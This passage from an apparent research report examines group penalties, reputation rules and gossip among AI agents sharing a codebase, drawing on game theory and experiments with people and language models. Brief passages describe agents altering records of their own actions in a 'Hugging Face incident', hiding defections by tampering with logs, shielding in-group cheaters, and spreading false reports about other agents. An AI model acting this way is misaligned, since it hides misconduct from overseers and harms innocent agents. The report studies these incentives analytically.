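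Policing within a group requires members who can see more than the owner can and who have some power over the culprit. A single company's agents may meet both conditions if the company lets them read each other's transcripts. The ten agents in the codebase probably don't, since they work for different companies and see little more than the shared log. Policing also has its own free-rider problem. One vigilant agent protects all ten from the penalty, so each would prefer that another agent keep watch.

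### How innocent members respond

An agent that never defects is penalized in about 13% of rounds under the group policy, compared with 0.6% when the owner penalizes only the named agent. Each penalty is 5.9 units, so the agent loses an average of about 0.74 units per round under the group policy. A company that gains less than that from working in the shared codebase will leave. Companies with honest agents are likely to leave first, because the others also gain from defecting.

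The 5 units that give an agent a reason to prevent a defection also give it a reason to hide one. An agent that sees a module disappear could quietly restore it, or alter the log before the owner reads it, and save all ten agents from the penalty. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did alter the records of their own actions. When the penalty falls only on the named agent, a witness gains almost nothing by covering for it. An owner can reduce the incentive to hide defections by sparing the other members if they identify the culprit and provide evidence, but this also gives them a reason to accuse an agent whether or not it is guilty.

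Group penalties are also easy for enforcers to abuse. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), who aimed to explain collective liability rather than recommend it, found that enforcers often act out of self-interest and bigotry. For example, the owner of a codebase could use one bad entry as an excuse to shut out a competitor's agents.

### Price wars and the value of telling agents apart

Economists have studied group punishment most closely in cartels, whose members agree to keep output low and prices high. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price might mean that a firm is secretly overproducing or that demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all raise output for a fixed period, which wipes out their cartel profits, and then they cooperate again.

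The threat of a price war deters cheating, so in equilibrium no firm cheats. Every price war therefore follows a fall in demand, and the firms know it. They have to start one anyway, because if they excused low prices, cheating would become safe. An owner whose group penalty deterred every defection would likewise have to keep penalizing all ten agents after false alarms.

Price wars waste money because everyone loses at once. The owner can avoid this waste by taking from the likelier culprit and giving to the others, provided that one agent's defection leaves different evidence from another's. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin made this condition precise in 1994. The log meets it. If A defects, the log names A 72% of the time and B only 2% of the time, and if B defects, the figures are reversed. So the owner could fine the named agent about 7 units and divide the money among the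 other nine. In a codebase without defections, each agent would then receive as much on average as it paid in mistaken fines. Each agent would also gain a little whenever another was named, which gives it a motive to make that happen. If the log recorded only that someone had defected, the evidence would be the same for every culprit, and the owner could do no better than to penalize everyone or an agent picked at random.

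Being able to tell members apart matters more as groups grow. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky found that in repeated games with many players, rewarding or punishing everyone together can sustain cooperation only under much more demanding conditions than incentives tailored to individuals require.

### Experiments on people

*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest experimental support for group penalties. Groups of four played a public-goods game for 50 rounds. In each round, players either put 20 tokens into a shared pot or kept them. They learned the group's exact total, but their information about each individual was wrong 40% of the time. Some groups had no punishment. In the others, players could punish individuals or the whole group, deciding either after seeing the results or beforehand, as a binding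 commitment. The table gives averages for the last ten rounds.

| | Share of players contributing | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 34% | 36.8 |
| Punish individuals, decided afterwards | 29% | 33.5 |
| Punish the group, decided afterwards | 30% | 33.7 |
| Punish individuals, committed beforehand | 50% | 35.1 |
| Punish the group, committed beforehand | 66% | 41.5 |

(Another of their regressions puts the last row at 62% and 40.0.)

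Punishing individuals did poorly because the evidence about them was weak. A player who kept the tokens gained 10. Even if the other three had all committed to take 15 tokens from anyone who seemed not to contribute, keeping the tokens raised the expected loss by only 9 (3 × 0.2 × 15). The committed group penalty took 20 tokens from everyone if any player kept the tokens, so a player who expected the others to contribute would be worse off keeping them.

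Group punishment without commitment did no better than no punishment. The penalty's effect also depended on how many players supported it. In each round of the committed version, everyone said whether they wanted the group penalty, and the computer carried out the choice of one randomly selected player. This allows a fair comparison, among groups with the same number of supporters, between rounds with the penalty and rounds without it. With three supporters out of four, 92% contributed when the penalty was in force and 56% when it wasn't. With one supporter, the figures were 55% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance, and players earned slightly less with the penalty than without it.

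Conditions in this experiment were more favorable to group penalties than those in the codebase, for two reasons. The group's total was always accurate, so a group that cooperated fully was never penalized, whereas the log produces false alarms. The players also chose the penalty themselves. Duell and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which the organizers imposed a similar penalty and contributions declined. An owner considering a group penalty should probably ask the ten companies to agree to it first.

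Chapkovski and Han found no benefit from group fines. They put 108 people into groups of three and checked each group's contributions in about a third of the rounds. If someone had contributed 10 tokens or fewer out of 20, either that person or the whole group lost 7 tokens. Average contributions were 8.2 tokens under individual fines and 8.1 under group fines. When players could also punish each other, the averages were 11.4 and 10.0, although this difference isn't statistically clear after accounting for repeated choices by the same people. So the prospect of a group fine did not lead players to police each other effectively.

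But neither kind of fine could have deterred a selfish player. Contributing the required 11 tokens cost a player 5.5 on balance, while the expected fine was about 2.3. The experiment is better evidence of how people feel about group fines, which a clear majority considered unfair, than of how well an adequate one would work.

Such resentment can cancel out the benefit. In *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, players were in subgroups of three, and a sanction on a subgroup applied to all its members. When one player had given nothing and the other two had given their fair share of €2, the fair players gave an average of €1.97 afterwards, compared with €2.37 for similar players in another condition. Free riders gave more after a sanction, but the fair players' cuts offset the increase.

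Larger experiments on lying are more favourable to collective punishment. *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*, by Schild, summarizes the studies in *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, which had 11,020 participants in total. Four of the six studies used a game in which people privately thought of a number, saw a random one, and earned money if they said the two matched. Nobody could tell whether an individual was lying, but too many matches in a group showed that some of its members were. Threatening everyone with a penalty reduced dishonesty by about 40%, comparable to the effect of individual punishment in other studies.

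The penalty itself may not have made the difference. Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues, in *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, ran the same game with 1,556 people and a group penalty too small to make lying unprofitable. The penalty reduced lying, but telling people how much dishonesty was acceptable, with no penalty, reduced it more. Similarly, Okamoto and colleagues found that a small fine made language models less likely to follow a rule. An owner should therefore try stating a clear rule before penalizing ten agents for what one did.

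### How AI agents treat a culprit's group

Nobody seems to have run Duell and colleagues' comparison on language-model agents. The closest evidence is from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), which tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. In most of the experiments, eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names divided points among their peers for ten rounds. Chen then added scripted events to each agent's history and asked the agent to divide ten points, some of which it could keep.

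In one script, a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agents then gave the cheater nothing. Their favouritism towards the group's other members changed by less than a point, also on 14 of the 15. By default, then, these agents punished only the cheater, at least when the group was their own.

The agents did turn against the group when it tolerated the offence. In another script, two named members of an agent's group targeted the agent for five rounds while the rest went along. With 12 of the 15 models, the agent then gave much less even to members who had not taken part, and mostly kept the points for itself.

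In-group policing largely repaired this. Chen compared an apology, the return of the stolen points, and a public reprimand of the two offenders by the rest of the group. For agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra, the table shows how many more of the ten points they gave to a member of their own group than to an outsider about 14 rounds later.

| Response to the offence | Favouritism towards own group |
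|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Apology | 6.1 |
| Return of the points | 6.9 |
| Reprimand by the rest of the group | 9.3 |

On 14 of the 15 models, the reprimand did the most to restore the agents' stated attachment to their group. On the stronger models, the victims still gave the offenders almost nothing. This roughly fits Fearon and Laitin's argument that when a group condemns its culprit, the victim keeps cooperating with the group's other members.

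Chen also found signs that agents shield members of their own group. Several of the older and smaller models treated a cheater from their own group more leniently than an outsider who did the same thing, by 1 to 4.3 points. After the scripted cheating, agents could give up a point to disavow the cheater publicly, and on 14 of the 15 models nearly all did. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, only 44% of agents on GPT-4.1 and 8% on o3 still did so. On this evidence, whether a group polices or protects its cheaters may depend on how the first few members respond.

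These were choices about points in short games, and the wording of the prompt changed the size of some of Chen's effects considerably. Chen also didn't test a group facing a penalty from outside, where the reason to hide a defection would be strongest.

### An owner who refuses to punish the innocent

Holmström's solution requires an employer willing to penalize people who may have done nothing wrong. Li and Schnedler ask what happens if the employer is unwilling. In their model, a project succeeds only if at least two people contribute. Any member can take charge and ask the others to help, and the employer sees only whether the project succeeded. The employer wants to blame a member only if that person was responsible, meaning that the employer expected them to bring about success and they caused the failure instead.

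Li and Schnedler prove that at most one member can be responsible in this sense. After a failure, the employer can't tell which member should have taken charge, and so blames no one. The members foresee this and do nothing. Calling the whole team responsible doesn't help, because an employer who cares about real guilt can't credibly threaten a group.

The proposed remedy is to name one person in advance and guarantee that nobody else will be blamed. That person then knows that a failure will be their fault, so they take charge and get help from the others. Without the guarantee, the employer could still blame anyone, and responsibility would be as diffuse as before.

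The codebase's owner could borrow this idea by making one company responsible each week for checking changes before they go into the shared code, and holding only that company liable for damage that gets through. That company might not have caused the damage, but it would have had the chance to stop it. In the model, though, members help because they find it unpleasant to refuse a colleague's request. The ten companies' agents may not find it unpleasant, so the responsible company would also need the power to reject their changes. The model is about projects that fail for lack of effort, and Li and Schnedler did not apply it to deliberate damage.

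Automating the group penalty would also make the threat credible, though only by removing the scruple that stood in its way.

### Reputations attached to groups

Groups can also suffer without any decision by the owner. If other agents can't remember or look up every agent they meet, they may judge a stranger by its group. The group's members then share one reputation, which any of them can damage by defecting.

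*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models a donation game in a population divided into many groups. Players knew the personal reputations of their own group's members but judged every outsider by the reputation of the outsider's group. Masuda searched 4,096 combinations of assessment rules and found that some sustained cooperation with everyone, while others sustained it only within groups. When players had to use the same rule for dealings inside and outside the group, only cooperation with everyone remained.

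Each group in the model is infinitely large, so one member's behaviour has no effect on the group's reputation. But if a member refuses to help outsiders, its own group may judge it badly and stop helping it. The model relies on this in-group policing to keep members honest towards outsiders. If copies of an AI model had no individual reputations among themselves, nothing in this theoretical model would discourage one copy from damaging the group's reputation.

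Without that internal discipline, cooperation gets harder to sustain as groups grow. In Stewart and Raihani (2022), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, a player decides whether to help a member of a group from how the group as a whole behaved in the last round. If k of its n members helped, the player helps with probability

p = s(k/n) + r

where r is the player's basic willingness to help and s is how strongly it responds to the group's record. With s = 1 and r = 0, one defector in a group of ten costs each member 10 percentage points of help. In a group of 100, the defector costs each member a single point, so it barely feels the consequences of its own behaviour, while 99 others share them.

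Players in the model copy strategies that earn more. A group's size, n, counts only the members a player actually deals with. When n is large, the ability of cooperative strategies to resist replacement by others falls roughly as 1/n², so doubling n cuts it to about a quarter. When help was worth 20 times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up, players were more likely than not to help members of groups of up to about 50. When it was worth five times as much, the limit was about ten. An agent on a busy platform could easily deal with more than ten copies of a popular model.

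Some recent theory seems to favour stereotyping. In *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped players by behaviour instead of by label. In their model, newcomers to a population sometimes ignored a partner's own reputation and relied on the general reputation of players who used the prevailing strategy. As newcomers did this more often, the number of stable combinations of a cooperative strategy and an assessment rule rose from 25 to 60.

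The additional strategies became stable because stereotyping put other cooperative strategies at a disadvantage. They had been losing only to those strategies and could already resist defectors, so their stability doesn't show that stereotyping protects anyone from defectors. Unconditional defectors never help, so it makes no difference to them which reputation they consult.

A better reason for refusing a whole group comes from a separate model. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied public-goods games, where a contribution benefits everyone present and a player can't exclude one bad partner. Under all of the most robust rules, a good player contributed if every partner had a good reputation and held back if exactly one had a bad one. With three players and the lowest returns to cooperation, only rules of this type survived.

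This strictness harms innocent partners and can also end cooperation. Under 12 of the 128 best combinations, a population that started with too few good reputations, or lost too many through errors, ended up with almost everyone labelled bad and nobody contributing. Language models tested in the same study became more inclined to punish as they received more social information, but they did not follow the whole rule. In the codebase, an agent can usually refuse one neighbour and still help the others, so it has less reason to be this strict.

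Agents that learn from experience can also adopt the behaviour of a larger group. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) modelled two groups whose members could consider both reputation and group membership. If the majority defected, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority did not have this effect on the majority.

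Chen's results suggest that better individual records would prevent some stereotyping. In one script, groups generally favoured their own members, but one member of the agent's group had been mean to it and one outsider had been generous. With group labels hidden, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. When the labels were visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched to slightly favouring their own group.

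Some models also pick up group bias by watching others. GPT-6 Astra almost always divided points evenly in live games, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which all the other players favoured theirs. Claude Opus 5.5 showed much less bias, with a gap of 0.8 points. If a few agents start refusing to deal with every agent that runs on a certain model, others that see this may copy them without any evidence of their own.

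### Which agents belong to the same group?

Depending on the purpose, an AI agent can be grouped by its model, the developer that trained it, the operator that runs it, or the host whose machines or network address it uses.

| Grouping | What its members share | What acting on the group could achieve | Who might suffer unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Weights, and so many of the same flaws | Keeps out faulty copies until someone has tested them | Operators whose instructions or controls prevent the fault |
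| Developer | Training methods and safety testing | Gives the developer a reason to fix its models | Users of its sound models |
| Operator | Instructions, permissions and a budget | Gives the operator a reason to supervise its agents | Few, if the operator really controls them all |
| Host or network address | Machines or a connection | Stops an attack quickly | Unrelated customers |

Copies of one model are easy to treat as a group because they can be as hard to tell apart as identical twins. DNA evidence from a 1999 rape in Grand Rapids, Michigan, pointed to twin brothers, and investigators could not tell which of them had done it. In *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, Pereira and van Prooijen (2018) proposed that people support collective punishment more when a group's members seem similar and interchangeable. *Understanding collective punishment*, a review of 47 studies, lists this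 as one of its causes. People who supervise AI agents may therefore be too quick to blame every copy.

When one copy of a model defects, agents would sometimes be right to suspect the other copies. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an update has given the model a flaw that makes every copy defect in 10% of rounds, and that without the flaw each copy defects in 1%. Before any incident, the expected defection rate for each copy is 1.45%. One confirmed defection raises the probability of the flaw to 34%, because flawed copies defect ten times as often, and raises the expected rate for every other copy to about 4%. If a second copy then defects, the probability of the flaw reaches 84%.

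This reasoning assumes that the cause lies in the model. If both defections came from agents with the same operator, the operator's instructions would explain them equally well, and copies of the model run by other operators would deserve less suspicion. If an agent shares only a network address with A, its defection is no evidence about A's weights or instructions, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of A unless both agents had been working from the same compromised machine.

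When a flaw is likely, it is sensible for the codebase's owner to restrict the affected version as a precaution, test some copies and readmit them if they pass. Penalizing the copies wouldn't remove the flaw. Penalizing the developer might lead to a repair, but a penalty has little influence if the owner is only one of the developer's thousands of customers. In that case, it would probably matter more if a few companies stopped using the model.

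The operator is the best target for deterrence, since it controls what its agents can do. Treating all of an operator's agents as one party also makes some attribution errors harmless. Suppose the ten agents belonged to two companies with five each. When the log listed the wrong agent, that agent would still belong to the right company in four cases out of nine. The log would therefore be right about the company after 89% of registered defections, compared with 80% for the individual agent. If the owner fined the listed agent's company, a defection would raise that company's risk of a fine by 77.5 percentage points, and an innocent company would be fined in 5.5% of rounds. This would deter defection more than fining the listed agent, with fewer mistakes. It would also give the company a reason to find the culprit itself, using transcripts the owner can't see.

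It only works if the owner knows which agents share an operator. Chocron and colleagues point out that a victim on the open internet often doesn't know this, and an operator could divide its agents among several names to keep each name's record clean. In coordinated attacks like the one on Hugging Face, the group that acted together may also not match any of these labels.

Real enforcers often act on whatever label they can see. Football authorities ban all of a club's travelling fans after a few of them riot. Schild gives the example of Italy's interior ministry, which did this to Roma and Fiorentina supporters in January 2026. A website can ask a company's crawlers to stay away by listing their name in its robots.txt file, which groups them by operator, but a crawler can ignore the request. Wikipedia's administrators sometimes block a whole range of network addresses to stop one vandal,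 which also locks out everyone else who edits from those addresses.

The other users of a blocked address can do little to prevent the next offence, since they usually don't know who the culprit is and can't see what it is doing. The host can see more and can disconnect a customer, so the owner may get a better result by reporting the problem to the host and setting the block to expire. Without an expiry date, the block may outlast the attack and affect whoever gets the address next.

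## Sharing verdicts with agents that were not involved

When agent A is named in the log, both the codebase's owner and the other nine agents can respond. The agents can do so by refusing to check their changes against A's code. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, A loses 27 units if all nine refuse once, which is nearly four times the 7-unit penalty that would deter A from a defection worth 5 units.

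Indirect reciprocity sustains cooperation by having agents help those with a good reputation for helping others and refuse the rest. It can work between agents that meet only once, because the reward for helping comes from another agent. But each agent has to judge events it took no part in, including refusals, any of which may be a punishment or a defection.

### Four rules for judging a refusal

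An assessment rule determines whether an observer labels another agent good or bad after seeing it act. The table shows the label an agent gets under four well-known rules, depending on what it did and on the observer's opinion of the recipient.

| Rule | Helped a good agent | Refused a good agent | Helped a bad agent | Refused a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
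| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

The rules differ only in the last two columns. Under image scoring, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own reputation. One accidental refusal can then set off a chain in which the next agent refuses the first and gets a bad label for it, a third refuses the second, and so on. Under simple standing, nothing an agent does to a bad recipient counts against it. Under stern judging, an agent paired with a bad recipient has to refuse it to get a good label. Under shunning, an agent paired with a bad recipient gets a bad label whatever it does.

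Most early work on these rules assumed public assessment, in which all agents share one opinion of each agent. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight rules that sustain cooperation in this setting despite occasional errors. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, list what these "leading eight" have in common:

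- A good agent that helps a good agent keeps its good label.
- An agent that refuses a good agent gets a bad label.
- A good agent that refuses a bad agent keeps its good label.
- A bad agent that helps a good agent gets a good label.

The three remaining cases all have a bad recipient, and either label is acceptable in each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. These include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, because those two penalize justified refusals.

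Stern judging produces the most cooperation when assessments are public. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) simulated a population of 100 in which the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, and errors occurred 1% of the time. Players helped about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

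### How one mistake spreads

Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own opinion of the others. Agents in a shared codebase do this if they rely on their own records or read the same log at different times, and one wrong label can then spread among them.

1. Agent B helps agent A. Agent A labels B good, but agent C misreads the event and labels B bad.
2. B later needs help from C. C refuses, because it considers B bad.
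3. A sees C refuse an agent that A considers good. Under all four rules, A labels C bad.
4. C needs help from A, and A refuses. Agent D did not see step 3 and still considers C good, so it labels A bad.

Only step 1 contains an error. Every later decision follows the rule, yet B, C and A all now have a bad reputation with at least one other agent.

If an agent in C's position refuses to help an agent it considers bad, others may mistake the refusal for a defection and punish it. If it helps, it may be rewarding a defector. This problem is known as the punishment dilemma (Pires and Santos, 2025, *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*).

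The rule determines whether a disagreement dies out or spreads. Suppose two observers disagree about B, and both watch C decide whether to help B.

| Rule | If C helps B | If C refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Both label C good | Both label C bad |
| Simple standing | Both label C good | They disagree about C |
| Shunning | They disagree about C | Both label C bad |
| Stern judging | They disagree about C | They disagree about C |

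Under stern judging, nothing C does can bring the two observers back into agreement. Stern judging is therefore the worst rule for repairing a difference of opinion, although it works best when everyone shares the same opinions.

### Cooperation when observers make mistakes

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, simulated 100 players who all used stern judging. On average, 99% of the population watched each interaction, and observers assigned the wrong label 1% of the time. Everyone started with a good reputation. Almost all observers still agreed about each player after 50 interactions, but after 5,000, or about 50 per player, their opinions looked random.

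They also proved that the share of good opinions under stern judging always ends up at exactly one half if observers miss any interactions or make any labelling errors. Better observation can delay this but can't prevent it. If observers saw every interaction and the only errors were failures to deliver intended help 1% of the time, the share would be 99%.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this collapse halves the payoff from cooperation. An agent that follows the rule helps half the time and receives help half the time, so it averages a total of 1 unit over one turn as helper and one as recipient, compared with 2 under full cooperation. An agent that never helps does better, averaging 1.5 units, because half the population considers it good too.

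The other rules on the list of eight are also vulnerable. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of them are no longer stable when observers sometimes misperceive an action. Even where one of the rules did evolve, frequent errors could considerably reduce cooperation.

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) analysed all 16 rules that use only the action and the recipient's reputation. Everyone saw every interaction, but each observer made its own labelling errors. A rule counted as evolutionarily stable if a few agents using any other rule would do worse than the agents using that rule. Only simple standing, shunning, and labelling everyone bad could meet this test. Labelling everyone bad is stable for any values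 of b and c, but nobody helps anyone. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range of conditions. Simple standing is stable in a wider range, which grows as errors become rarer.

### Why agents need to know what others think

Even simple standing becomes unstable if help is too valuable relative to its cost. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) explains this with two quantities: h, the share of opinions that are good, and h_G, the probability that one agent considers B good given that another does. h_G equals h if opinions are independent and 1 under public assessment.

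Suppose that all agents use simple standing and watch every interaction, and that each mislabels an action with a small probability μ. Then h is about 1 − 2μ and h_G about 1 − μ. If C considers B bad, the probability that another agent considers B good is

h(1 − h_G) / (1 − h) ≈ μ / 2μ = 1/2.

If C refuses B, half of the observers will label C bad. An agent that would have helped C withholds that help, worth b, if it labels C bad. On average, C saves c by refusing B but loses b/2, so refusing is worthwhile only if b is less than 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, C would lose 1.5 units to save 1, so it does better to help everyone. But once enough agents help everyone, defectors no longer lose anything by defecting.

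Cooperation may still be possible at b = 3. Murase and Hilbe point to earlier work in which agents using simple standing coexisted with agents that helped everyone, and together they kept out defectors. Nobody has shown whether such a mixture would survive against a wider range of strategies.

If opinions are fully independent, though, no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable. C would benefit from knowing what the observers think of B, but its own opinion of B doesn't tell it. C can therefore do at least as well by ignoring its opinion and either helping everyone or refusing everyone.

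These stability results assume that agents switch to strategies that earn more. For deployed language models, the operator would usually have to make that change. Disagreement can spread without any switching, as it did among Uchida and Sasaki's players, who never changed their rule. It could therefore also spread among ten agents whose operators had all instructed them to use stern judging.

A wrong name in a log would do more damage than the errors in these models, because it creates two wrong opinions, one about the innocent agent and one about the culprit. Observers in the models always know who acted, and can only be wrong about which label the action deserves.

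### Gossip and joint observation

Agents can reduce disagreement by telling each other their opinions. Murase and Hilbe analyse a gossip model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which agents repeatedly copy an opinion about a third agent from one another. If τ is the amount of gossip between observations, then

1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

With no gossip, τ is 0 and opinions are independent. As τ grows, the model approaches public assessment. For b = 3, c = 1 and a labelling error rate of 2%, the model's formulas imply that stern judging, which would collapse without gossip, becomes stable when τ reaches about 0.2. At that level, if one agent considers B good, another is 18% less likely than usual to consider B bad. Agents help about 60% of the time when τ is 0.2 and about 94% of the time when τ is 1.

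But this kind of gossip makes agents agree without making their opinions more accurate. When agents copy opinions at random, the expected share of wrong opinions about B stays the same. A mistake is about as likely to spread as an equally common correct opinion. An agent can exploit this by deliberately spreading a false report.

Watching the same events also brings opinions closer together, but how much it helps depends on the rule. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations with 100 players, a 2% error rate and everyone watching, h_G was about 0.98 under simple standing but 0.5 under stern judging. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, simulated 171 strategies and found that some led to high agreement even though the players never communicated. Agreement depends on whether agents hold the same opinions about the same individuals, as well as on how many opinions are good. If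 60% of all opinions are good, two agents agree about a third agent 52% of the time when opinions are independent (0.6² + 0.4²), and all the time when everyone considers the same 60% of agents good.

Simple standing promotes agreement because an agent that helps gets a good label from everyone who sees the action correctly, whatever they think of the recipient. An owner who can choose the rule but can't make agents communicate should therefore prefer simple standing to stern judging.

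### Leniency and graded reputations

Agents can be lenient toward an agent they consider bad by sometimes helping it or by sometimes changing its label to good. Under simple standing, occasional help seems safer because every observer labels the helper good, even if they disagree about the recipient. Changing labels at random creates new disagreements. If each observer independently changes a bad label to good 10% of the time, two observers who had agreed that an agent was bad will disagree about it 18% of the time.

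Either kind of leniency makes a good reputation less valuable. If agents help those with a bad label a fraction g of the time, a good label brings only 3(1 − g) extra units. An agent gives up 1 unit when it helps another to earn that label, so helping remains worthwhile as long as g is below two-thirds. This limit holds only if every label is correct, and errors would lower it.

Agents can also keep a score for every other agent and refuse to help one only when its score falls too low. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) proposes these graded opinions as a remedy for private, noisy information. One mistaken observation then doesn't have to make others refuse to help a trusted agent. But a real defector with a high score can also defect several times before anyone refuses it, just as it could if the owner waited for a third log entry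 before suspending it.

### A shared record

If all the agents in the codebase take their labels from one record, private disagreement disappears, and stern judging works again. But every agent will also copy any mistake in the record.

At the error rates in the worked case, the log has a false entry against an innocent agent A in about 0.6% of rounds. If all nine other agents rely on it, they all label A bad at once. Suppose instead that each of the nine keeps its own log, with the same error rates and independent errors. The average number of agents that mislabel A per round stays the same, but the mistakes are spread over more rounds. At least one agent mislabels A in about 5.5% of rounds, and all nine almost never do so at once. A loses less each time, but each mistake can start a chain of refusals like the one that began with C.

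A shared record is also easier to correct. If the owner finds that A was innocent, one amended entry can restore its reputation with every agent that checks the record again. With private records, A would have to persuade each agent separately, and it might not know which ones considered it bad.

The best option may be to pool evidence before any agent decides on a label. If the agents blamed A only when at least five of the nine independent logs listed it as the defector, they would identify it after 92% of its defections, compared with 72% for a single log, and would almost never blame it when it was innocent. This requires nine independent sources, because nine agents that have all read the same log have only one piece of evidence.

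It also matters whether agents share events or verdicts. If they share only a list of who helped whom, agents that apply different assessment rules will still disagree. Sharing verdicts avoids that problem but makes the agents depend on whoever decides the verdicts. The log in the worked case lists defections, so it combines events and verdicts. It doesn't settle how the agents should judge a member of the group that later refuses A.

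### A coordinated artificial agent

Pires and Santos considered a different remedy, in which one artificial agent deals with everyone and follows a fixed strategy. All its copies share the same opinions. The rest of the population, which represents people, can switch strategies over time. In the codebase, the equivalent might be an owner-run maintenance agent that helps only those it considers good.

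The simulated population had 100 members, and errors in carrying out and judging actions each occurred 1% of the time. With private opinions and no artificial agent, cooperation was close to zero under three of the four rules, even when recipients gained far more from help than helpers gave up. Under the fourth rule, image scoring, cooperation was higher but stayed below 65%.

Adding the artificial agent raised cooperation under every rule. Under image scoring and simple standing, cooperation clearly improved even when only a small share of interactions involved the agent. Under shunning and stern judging, little changed until that share passed a threshold, and then cooperation jumped to nearly 100%. These gains required the agent to discriminate in whom it helped. When it helped everyone, cooperation under image scoring and simple standing fell as interactions with it became more frequent.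 When it helped nobody, cooperation fell in most cases.

More cooperation didn't always come with more agreement. Disagreement among people fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, where people had previously agreed mainly because they considered almost everyone bad. The results also depended on how people judged the artificial agent. In the main experiments, people judged it only by whether it helped, as some research suggests they do with machines. When they judged it by the same rule they used for each other, stern judging no longer reduced disagreement.

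The remedy makes everyone dependent on the artificial agent. Once people in the simulation interacted with it often, most of them stopped checking reputations and helped everyone, leaving the artificial agent to punish defectors. If it then failed or left, few others would be ready to refuse a defector. When it misjudged someone, all its copies made the same mistake. The model also omits the cost of the artificial agent's help, which the codebase's owner would have to pay.

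### Which rules language models apply

Agents from different companies may not apply the same rule when they judge each other without instructions. Pires, Samson and colleagues tested this with 21 language models and 43,200 prompts. Each prompt described someone who helped or refused to help another person, gave the second person's reputation, and asked the model to label the first person good or bad.

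All the models except Llama 2 7B generally agreed that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They differed over bad recipients. Most labelled helping one as good but varied in how they judged refusing one, which put them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models in a family tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Nearly all the models' labels also varied somewhat with the gender and cultural background that a person's name suggested, and more with the situation.

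The prompts contained no wrong information about who had helped or refused. The researchers introduced errors, at a rate of 1%, only when they put the models' rules into simulated populations. The rule of Llama 3.3 70B led to the most cooperation among the models they compared when reputations were public, but to almost none when they were private. The rule of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, led to moderate cooperation that held up well when opinions were private.

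Newer models have since replaced those, so the particular rules matter less than the variation between them. Vague instructions may not be enough to remove that variation. When the researchers asked four of the models to imagine themselves in the helper's place, the models moved towards different rules. When told to maximize cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which suits private reputations but makes every justified punishment look bad. Writing the four cases of the chosen rule into each agent's instructions would probably work better.

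An agent can also learn the rule that others follow. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained a single learning agent, which was not a language model, in populations that used versions of simple standing or stern judging. From public observations alone, it learned whom to help and what to report about others, and it earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Several standard learning methods failed and ended up always acting the same way.

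### Gossip among self-interested models

The clearest test of gossip is *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, in which Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a repeated donation game. They instructed each agent to maximize its own long-term payoff. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could never return a favour. After each interaction, the recipient could broadcast a message about the donor to everyone, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

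In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation in this game if the game has no known end and agents care enough about the future. A donor becomes a recipient in the next round. If it refuses to donate, it saves c now but loses b in the next round if others hear about the refusal. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if γ, the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one, is at least c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is one-third. If everyone knows when the game will end, the incentive to cooperate disappears in the last round, and therefore in every earlier one.

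The experiments used γ = 0.99. The table shows how often agents helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

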